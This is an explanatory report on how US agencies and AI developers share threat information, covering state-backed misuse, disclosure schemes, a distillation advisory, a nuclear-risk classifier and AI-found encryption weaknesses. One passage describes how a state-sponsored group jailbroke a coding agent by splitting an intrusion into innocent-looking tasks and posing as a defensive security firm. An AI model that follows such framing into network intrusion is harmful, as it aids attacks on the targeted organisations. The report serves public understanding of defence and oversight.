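CAISI, the NSA, CISA and other agencies published advice on control incidents, such as the Medicare breach, on 20 October 2026. It lists ten practices for organisations that train and evaluate models. The NSA says organisations that follow the advice should be better able to plan for, recognise, triage, contain and report these incidents.

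The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices but cannot punish those that don't. Their announcement sets no deadline for reports and names no office to receive them. A company that finds its agent inside someone else's network therefore still has to decide whom to tell, as OpenAI did with Services Australia. It could call the network's owner, CISA, CAISI, the FBI or all of them. The advice could still help organisations recognise breaches, since the Medicare breach went unrecorded for up to eight weeks and no one could contain or report it in that time.

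### Reports of state-backed misuse

Developers are generally more forthcoming about misuse by outsiders. They can see what users type into their models, and several employ investigators who look for spies and criminals among their users. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced they had shut down accounts linked to five state-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since published such findings regularly.

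Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

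The attackers chose the targets and built a system that used Claude to attack them. To get past the model's safeguards, they broke the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The humans stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

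Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings in November.

Agencies could hardly have collected this information alone. A victim sees its own network, and the NSA may see a foreign group's communications, but Anthropic could read the instructions the attackers gave its model across all the targets. Anthropic couldn't see what the group did with other companies' models, and would see nothing if the group switched to running an open-weight model on its own computers.

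Some security researchers complained that the public report left out technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could look for in their own networks. Anthropic may have given these to the authorities privately. Companies have mixed motives for publishing. A report that a spy agency found Claude useful is embarrassing, but it also advertises how capable the model is and how carefully Anthropic watches its users. No law required Anthropic to report the campaign, and another company might have closed the accounts and told nobody.

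### A proposal for coordinated disclosure

The 2024 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a more orderly system. The system covers dual-use capabilities, which they define as abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. They modelled it on how security researchers handle software flaws, telling the software's maker privately and publishing only after the maker has had time to fix the flaw.

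The process has three roles. A *finder* discovers the capability and reports it to a *coordinator*. Finders include a developer's own testers, outside evaluators, independent researchers and government testers. The coordinator is a single government office that sorts reports by subject and urgency and passes the serious ones to *defenders*, who can act on them. The defenders would be working groups of agencies and companies, with each group responsible for one kind of risk.

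O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a company finds that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA, which leads the cyber group. CISA checks the company's tests, finds the result alarming and takes it to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model. Over the following months, agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems and get them fixed. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and attacks those systems with little success.

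The plan works only if the defenders get enough of a head start. For that, adversaries must either not know that the capability exists or lack a model that has it. The trusted-partner stage of Executive Order 14409 resembles the last part of this scenario, but the US still has nothing like the duty in the first part to report what the company found halfway through training.

#### Cost

The coordinator would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office of 15 people handling 100 to 1,000 reports a year would cost about $8 million annually, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They expected most reports to come from five to ten companies that tested their models roughly every three months. The estimate excludes the defenders' work, which would probably cost far more. Qualified staff may be harder to find than the money. An office that received too many trivial reports could also miss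 an important one, and companies might well send trivial reports if they feared penalties for leaving something out.

#### Leaks

Developers worry that the government would fail to protect their trade secrets or would embarrass them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the coordinator collect only what it needs to sort the reports, which would protect details such as training methods. But if a foreign intelligence service saw even a one-sentence report that a certain company's model can now hack into power stations, it would know what to steal and where to find it. The coordinator would therefore need security about as good as the intelligence agencies', which would make it harder to share warnings with the banks and utilities that need them.

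#### Incentives to look away

A company that must report whatever it finds in testing may choose to run fewer tests, because a bad result could delay a profitable release. Testing also carries some legal risk, since a researcher who gets a model to output nuclear secrets might be breaking the law by receiving them. The paper recommends that companies face no regulatory penalties for what they report, that the law protect employees who speak up, and that Congress pay for government testing.

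Legal protection removes one reason to stay silent, but a company could still lose sales if it found something bad. Government testing seems a better answer, because the company then doesn't decide how thoroughly to test. Congress could also require particular tests, although any fixed list would omit dangers nobody had thought of. The 2023 threshold was crude, but it had the advantage that a developer always knows roughly how much computing power it has used, even if it would rather not know what the model can do.

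#### Who would act on the report?

The imaginary case is also an easy one, because software flaws can be fixed and CISA is an obvious agency to lead. O'Brien and colleagues concede that no agency clearly owns risks such as a model deceiving its operators, and they would leave these with the coordinator until a more suitable body was found. Agencies do exist for biological risks, but War on the Rocks argued in 2026 that government and industry had no established way to share information about such risks from AI, while their arrangements for cyber threats were more developed. A company that discovered a dangerous biological capability in its model could tell CAISI if it had a testing agreement with the agency.

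## What do agencies tell developers about threats?

US agencies tell developers which foreign groups are targeting them, how those groups work and what traces they leave. Most warnings are private, so outsiders can judge the effort only from the few that become public. The most detailed public warning came in September 2026, when three agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. In December the NSA said it was working with AI companies on a common defence against foreign spies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

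### How a warning travels

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign intelligence officer plans to log in to an American developer's network with a contractor's stolen password, using three rented servers, and copy a model's weights. The NSA may well have collected the messages under Section 702, its power to target foreigners abroad. That authority expired earlier in 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027, when the last annual court certification ends (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

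The NSA's analysts write a secret report and then a second version that the company may see. Intelligence officers call the second version a tearline, because it traditionally sat below a line where the reader could tear the page. The tearline might give the addresses of the three servers and suggest checking contractors' accounts. It would omit the officer's name and any hint that the NSA had read the officer's messages. If hardly anyone else could know the addresses, sharing them might expose the source, so the analysts might withhold them until the servers also turned up in less sensitive intelligence.

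An NSA official could then brief an executive who has a clearance, or FBI agents could call the company's security team. The team searches its login records for the addresses, finds the contractor's account, locks it and works out what the intruder opened. Ideally it also reports back what it found. If the same intruder used two more servers, the NSA can look for those elsewhere and may find another victim. But no general law requires the developer to reply, and its lawyers may advise against it.

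The agencies don't always have to warn developers about threats. A 2015 intelligence directive requires them to warn the intended victims of killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but it does not cover the theft of a company's secrets.

### Private warnings from the NSA and the FBI

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020, mainly to help defence contractors. The centre is an unclassified hub that includes SISC, and it gives contractors free services such as a filter that blocks connections to known malicious websites. An engineer at an AI company who receives an odd server address can ask an analyst there what it means, which is hard to do with a published bulletin. But NSPM-11 provides for partnerships with willing companies, so a small developer that has never spoken to the NSA may not benefit.

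The FBI often contacts victims directly through its field offices. It also sends written notices to groups of companies. Some notices list technical traces to search for, and others describe broader trends. Many carry a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which limits how far recipients may share them. TLP:RED is for the named recipients only, TLP:AMBER for people in their organisation and its clients who need to know, TLP:GREEN for their wider community and TLP:CLEAR for everyone.

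The FBI and developers sometimes act together. In June 2026, Google sued a Chinese criminal network that had used its Gemini model to build hundreds of fake websites for financial scams. Threat Beat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Google said it was coordinating with the FBI and mobile phone companies for the first time to shut down a network.

In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's records of cyber victims were too incomplete and unreliable to show whether the bureau had notified all of them.

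### CISA's playbook and the missing AI-ISAC

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for companies that want to share information about attacks on AI systems (CISA, 2025). It contains checklists of what to send, such as which AI system the attacker targeted, how they got in and what traces they left. CISA then checks the report, combines it with information it already has and warns others who may be at risk. Everything in the playbook is voluntary. CISA tried out the approach in two exercises with AI companies in 2024, but it has since lost many of its staff. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA is also absent from the public discussion of the task force, which experts said could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

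The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised something more permanent, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Banking, water and other industries already have ISACs, whose members warn each other about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first devoted to a technology instead of an industry.

In the last detailed official update, on 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies, that they were considering several options, and that there was no timeline. He also said officials wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed to set up a parallel group. As of early December, there was no public sign that the centre had opened.

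Some in the industry doubt that AI needs a new information-sharing centre. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues for using the existing ones. These can pass on public warnings. WaterISAC, the water utilities' centre, sent its members the distillation advisory two days after it came out (*Joint Advisory*, 2026). But a water utility can do almost nothing about distillation, while a developer would want to compare suspicious accounts with other developers.

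The AI-ISAC would have to serve both AI developers and critical infrastructure organisations. Under the Action Plan, it is supposed to share AI threat information across all critical infrastructure, which includes thousands of organisations. A developer would not want to describe an attempted theft of its weights to that many organisations. The AI-ISAC might solve this by having a small inner group of developers and a larger group that receives only finished warnings.

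A more ambitious proposal would make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools.

### The Treasury clearinghouse

The government launched Gold Eagle, Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July 2026. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them. If two developers' models scan the same widely used program, its maintainers may receive hundreds of reports, many of them duplicates, with no indication of which matter most.

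Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws from government and industry, coordinates scans to verify them, ranks the flaws and sends out information on fixes. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in reports. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said developers of open-source AI models were included but did not name any, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A developer can therefore use Gold Eagle to report flaws its model has found and to learn which flaws in its own systems are most urgent.

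SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle mostly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Protection matters because a ranked list of unfixed flaws in American infrastructure would be extremely useful to an attacker. Companies may also wonder what the NSA will do with a flaw before it is fixed, since the agency helped set up Gold Eagle and also breaks into foreign networks.

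Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, but they expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. That may be more useful than finding flaws, which is now easy.

### The exchange among companies

Developers can also warn each other without going through the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, threats such as unauthorised access, and worrying capabilities they find in their models.

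The benefit of sharing warnings is clearest for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others with small changes, so a warning from Google could let Anthropic block it before anyone tries it on Claude. A warning could also help when a foreign group loses its accounts at one company and opens new ones at another.

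Agencies are not parties to the agreement, so developers get no secret intelligence through it. xAI, whose Grok models the Chinese companies allegedly also copied, was not a signatory in 2025. The forum does not publish what its members exchange. A company that found something embarrassing about its own model would have little reason to tell its competitors.

### The 2026 advisory on distillation

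On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told agencies that mainly Chinese actors were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share information about the campaigns with companies and help them coordinate. A Lawfare critique called these commitments underwhelming. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

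NSA, CISA and the FBI published the details on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models over millions of exchanges.

| Company | Period | Some of the American models | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
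| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | Several Claude, GPT and Gemini models, Grok 4 | Reasoning and specialised skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o | Software engineering and mathematics, among other skills, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
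| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding and agents for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American developers don't sell access to their models in China, so the companies allegedly went through "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access and hide who is using it. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, because this teaches another model the method as well as the answer. MiniMax switched its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

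#### What the agencies advise

The agencies ask developers to look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a single subscription with as much traffic as a large business. They also ask developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, for example by giving less of the reasoning, so that the copied data is less useful. Finally, they ask developers to exchange information with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, because a company that spreads its requests over many services may look harmless to each.

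The agencies want developers to secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, who use a model's answers to train their own models. A distiller who knew about the changes would just switch accounts. The agencies do want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told about them. But a hospital system that sends a model thousands of similar questions might look like a distiller, and it could be paying for worse answers without knowing.

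The government gives the least help with the third recommendation, although it's the one that needs the most. SecureWorld observes that the agencies don't say who would convene the companies or what legal protection the companies would have. The Frontier Model Forum could do some of the convening, but cloud providers and resellers outside it would have to take part too.

#### How strong is the evidence?

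The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but their figures aren't enough to show whether that is true. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of its training data. A small share can still matter a great deal, because developers usually teach reasoning late in training with far fewer examples. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 at one such stage for R1. A few million good answers from Claude would be plenty for such a stage, but nobody outside these companies knows how much worse their models would be without those answers.

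Some details in the agencies' account look careless. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, both months after R1 and V3 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the agencies don't explain this. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. They also list Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana as two models, although they are the same one.

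The main accusation doesn't depend on these details. Anthropic had published its own evidence in February 2026, describing about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It had also described MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. Some of what the agencies told developers in September had therefore been public for seven months. The advisory added three more companies and a picture across several American developers that no single developer could have put together from its own records.

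The evidence about the Chinese government's role is weaker. The agencies write that the government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that it directed them. Any such evidence may be classified. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American developers face lawsuits from authors and artists over the material they trained on. Those lawsuits may reduce sympathy for the developers, but they have no bearing on whether the Chinese campaigns took place.

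### A nuclear secret in the form of a filter

An agency can sometimes let a developer benefit from secret knowledge without revealing it. Anthropic and the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, did this with a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with the Claude model into worrying and harmless ones.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which had been testing Anthropic's model Claude for nuclear risks since 2024, gave the company a list of signs that a conversation was becoming dangerous. The people best able to recognize these signs know weapons secrets that they are not allowed to share with Anthropic, so the NNSA's experts wrote the list at a classification level that the company's engineers could see. The engineers used it to build a classifier meant to distinguish a student's question about reactors from an attempt to design a bomb. They tested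 the classifier on invented prompts, so they did not have to show the government real users' conversations.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. If the misses were independent, someone who asked three dangerous questions would have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of escaping notice. The real chance is probably higher, since a person who finds a wording that works once can use it again.

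The absence of false alarms is less reassuring, because a test of this kind is small compared with real traffic. If it had included 100 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly have been up to about 3%, which would mean many false alarms for a service with millions of users. Anthropic did see some false alarms once it used the classifier on real conversations, for instance when people discussed news from the Middle East. Looking at several related conversations together helped to identify them. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's own red team, who were testing Claude with harmful prompts and did not know the classifier was running.

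Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the underlying tests. If Claude never learned sensitive nuclear information, Khlaaf argued, its failure to reveal any proves little about whether the NNSA asked the right questions. This is a fair criticism of the tests as a measure of Claude's knowledge, but it applies less to the filter, which classifies what users are trying to do and may be useful even if Claude couldn't help them. The filter does nothing, however, if a thief runs stolen weights on other machines.

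The idea has a precedent in network security. Under a Homeland Security programme called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the government gave secret signs of attacks to a few approved internet companies, which used them to block attacks on their customers without showing the customers the signs. In 2014 the department's inspector general found that the programme had grown slowly, with about 40 infrastructure organisations taking part, and that officials' manual review of the signs had made their quality uneven. A filter at a developer can protect everyone who might suffer from misuse without each of them having to enrol, but someone at the NNSA still has to keep the list up to date.

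### Why so little gets through

Officials can lose their careers for revealing a secret but rarely suffer for classifying too much, so they have good reason to choose the higher classification when in doubt. In 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told two senators that flaws in the classification system were undermining national security. A 2013 executive order had already directed agencies to produce unclassified reports quickly when they learned of a cyber threat to a specific American target. But an official must still decide what is safe to release in each report, and an intruder can copy a model's weights in the meantime.

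A security clearance often takes months to obtain, and generally only US citizens can have one. Many researchers and engineers at AI companies are foreign nationals. Suppose one of a developer's three cleared executives learns that an attacker is inside a particular cluster of servers. The executive can't explain this to the engineer who runs the cluster if that engineer has no clearance, and the engineer may object to an unexplained order to shut down an expensive training run. Agencies can let people see classified information for a single day in an emergency, but they first have to know whom to invite.

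Giving more people clearances would help somewhat, but foreign services could recruit any of them. Writing warnings for uncleared engineers from the start would probably help more. These warnings would include the addresses, file names and account patterns the engineers need, but not how the NSA found them.

### Liability, antitrust and the 2015 law

Companies also worry about what happens to information after they share it. A lawyer warns in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle could face a lawsuit or questions from regulators. If criminals later used the flaw, customers might point to the report as proof that the bank had known about it.

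The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exists largely to calm such fears. It lets companies share signs of cyber threats with each other and the government, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so if they follow its rules. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, which otherwise restricts cooperation between competitors, and shields the shared information from public records requests.

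Congress has repeatedly let the law lapse and then revived it for a few months at a time. It was due to expire again on 11 December 2026. A spending bill that House members introduced on 8 December would extend it, but only briefly, according to Matishak. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The Trump administration has asked for a renewal of several years, and business groups want ten (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Paul is leaving the chair, and Democrats take control of the committee in 2027, so a longer renewal may become easier.

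Sharing remains legal if the law lapses, but a company's lawyers may want to review each message that the law used to protect. A warning about an attack in progress could be useless by the time they finish.

Even when it is in force, the law may not fully cover distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that "solely" violate consumer terms of service, and the agencies' complaint is partly that Chinese companies broke such terms. Most of the campaigns probably fall outside the exclusion because they also used fake identities and jailbreaks. But a developer's lawyer would have to judge whether the exclusion applies to the overuse of a few hundred premium subscriptions. Congress could fix this by naming distillation in the law when it next renews it.

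Antitrust worries are also stronger for AI developers than for most companies. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to break competition law. Sharing a suspicious server address seems safe under that statement, but an agreement among rival developers on which customers to refuse or give worse answers to is less clearly allowed, because competitors who jointly shut out a customer can look like a cartel.

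Group discussions lost some legal protection in 2026, when Homeland Security replaced an older council for infrastructure companies with one called ANCHOR-CI. The new council lacks the liability protections that members had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed standards for how developers share security information and ways to encourage infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force has not announced any new protection.

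### What audits of older programmes found

The 2015 law also led Homeland Security to build Automated Indicator Sharing, a large system through which computers at agencies and companies could exchange signs of attacks within minutes. In 2020 the department's inspector general found that membership had grown but few members sent anything back. Many of the signs also lacked context. A server address is hard to use if nobody explains what the attacker did with it, because blocking it might cut off legitimate customers.

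In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of signs shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. An important cause was that one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The liability protection was in force throughout those years, so it was not enough on its own to make companies share. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2026 that experts still favoured a long-term renewal of the protection.

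These findings suggest that the NSA's kind of sharing, in which analysts and engineers talk to each other, would work better than a large automated feed. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so agencies could realistically explain each warning to them. With so few developers, though, the exchange could lose a large share of its information if one company stopped taking part after a leak or a quarrel.

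In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that 14 agencies used 11 methods to share cyber threat information with infrastructure companies, and recommended that the government measure whether these methods worked. Officials could record how long each warning took to reach a developer, whether the developer already knew about the threat, and whether anyone locked an account or fixed a flaw because of the warning. Counting messages would not be enough, as the automated system had once sent millions. The White House announced no measures of effectiveness when it launched Gold Eagle.

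## What happened when developers told the NSA about AI progress against encryption?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption. Unnamed sources say the agency had also asked the companies to pause this research. In no other public case have the government and AI developers shared as much information with each other, although both still won't say which encryption is affected.

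### What public-key encryption protects

Two people who share a secret key can use it to scramble their messages. But a browser and a bank's website usually have no shared key when they first connect, and anyone on the network might be listening. Public-key encryption lets the two computers reach the same secret key by exchanging public numbers and combining them with private ones. An eavesdropper who sees only the public numbers can't work out the key. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer. Paoletto says in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects bank logins, calls and chats, as well as cars and a city's electrical grid.

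All of this relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main public-key methods, the owner multiplies two huge prime numbers and publishes the result. Multiplying them takes an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from a product of the recommended size. The other method uses elliptic curves. The best publicly known attack on a standard 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. At a billion billion steps a second, a machine would need about ten trillion years to finish.

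A large enough quantum computer could reverse both calculations quickly, using a method the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. No one is known to have built such a machine. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines post-quantum cryptography as algorithms designed to be secure against quantum computers. These algorithms run on ordinary computers and rely on different mathematical problems. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, so replacements for RSA and elliptic curves existed well before the events of 2026.

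### The private disclosures

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration and the developers had been privately discussing AI progress against encryption since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei names no sources for this account.

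Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed part of VandeHei's account. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses, promptly reported them to the government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). Google did not sign the statement. The two companies did not say which agencies they told, so the evidence for CAISI's role still comes from VandeHei.

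The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the encryption method itself is weaker than people thought and users may have to replace it. If the problem were a programming mistake, the software's maker could send out a corrected version that uses the same method.

How urgently they need to do so depends on how much easier the attack has become. If a new method cut the work of attacking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^100, cryptographers might call the curve broken, but the imaginary machine above would still need about 40,000 years for each key. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks. Neither company has published anything that shows how much its findings reduce the work.

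### The warnings of 2 December

The NSA addressed its warning to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems. It said the companies' discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat". It advised organisations to list everywhere they rely on vulnerable methods, assess the risks and start replacing the most important ones. It gave special attention to the cryptography built into hardware to check that a device's software is genuine, because owners may be unable to change it after purchase.

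*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that operators of national security systems already had to make some of these changes by 1 January under the NSA's existing plan. In June, Trump had also signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the national move to post-quantum cryptography. But a mathematician who works on cryptography told Paoletto that a warning like this from the NSA was "quite rare".

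The same day, the NSA and two other agencies issued the calmer joint statement, in which they said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Both messages can be true. An attack that is two years away, or that only a rich government could afford, and only against a few keys, would not be an immediate and widespread threat, but it would still be a good reason to hurry. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster transition.

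None of these documents said which methods the discoveries affected, so outsiders tried to work it out. In its detailed guidance the NSA had told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that are widely used to secure websites, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the methods it flagged that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects this and other claims:

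- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
- The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was broken in the cryptographer's sense of the word.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories, and called the transition a strategic priority, not an emergency.

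Prince had at least been briefed, but the government has not confirmed any of these technical details. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Investors reacted without waiting for clarification. Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, lost more than 20% of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

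### Anthropic's published lattice results

Part of the confusion came from separate work that Anthropic had published two days before the warnings, in which an internal Claude model found new results about lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given location, seem hard even for quantum computers. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on the difficulty of such problems.

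The Record reported that week that Anthropic had published four papers. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes an attack using a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives about 10^30 steps and a typical exponential one about 10^301. Such formulas leave out details that affect how much computation the attack would actually need, and it would also need a large quantum computer.

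The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published an *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* on the day the papers came out. The group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. It also told organisations to speed up their plans and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

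The papers therefore concern the new encryption methods, while the weaknesses that the companies disclosed only privately are in older ones. Anthropic and OpenAI say the two sets of results are unrelated, and Britain's cybersecurity agency also treats them as separate. Someone who confused them could easily have concluded that the NSA was telling everyone to move to encryption that Anthropic had just attacked.

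NIST did little to prevent this mistake. Soghoian, an independent security expert and critic of the NSA, points out that NIST named no algorithms and that its statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. So the only official assessment of the private findings is the one three agencies made in consultation with the companies.

### The statements of 5 December

On Saturday 5 December the administration and the two companies tried again, this time together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) takes its title from a US official who also assured the public that "bank accounts are not being drained". The White House circulated the companies' statement along with one from Clayton, the intelligence director. Clayton called the companies' cooperation with the government essential to national security and said the companies must act responsibly, as they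 had promised in their accord with the White House.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and would move their critical systems sooner. This may be the best public evidence of how seriously they take the findings, since replacing encryption across a large company is expensive and disruptive. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

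### The reported pause

The next day VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the developers to pause their work on this mathematics, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, said that all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request, though VandeHei had written that it was unclear whether all of them had done so.

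| Company | Reported pause | What the company told Reuters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | On hold since October, according to one source | No response |
| Google | Effectively at a standstill since November | No response |
| OpenAI | Recently paused, as The Information had reported on 30 November | Referred Reuters to the joint statement of 5 December |

The same two people said the NSA was considering longer-lasting rules and had shared them with the companies. Under these rules, staff would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, commercial users would find it harder to use AI to look for weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their own work and then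 forbid them to see it.

On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to defend against foreign spies "while simultaneously advancing research that improves national security" (quoted in Lotz). The Straits Times took this as an apparent response to the reports about cryptography. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow cryptography research. The NSA could have asked for such a pause and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general, so it disputed the reports' account of its aims more clearly than it disputed having made the request.

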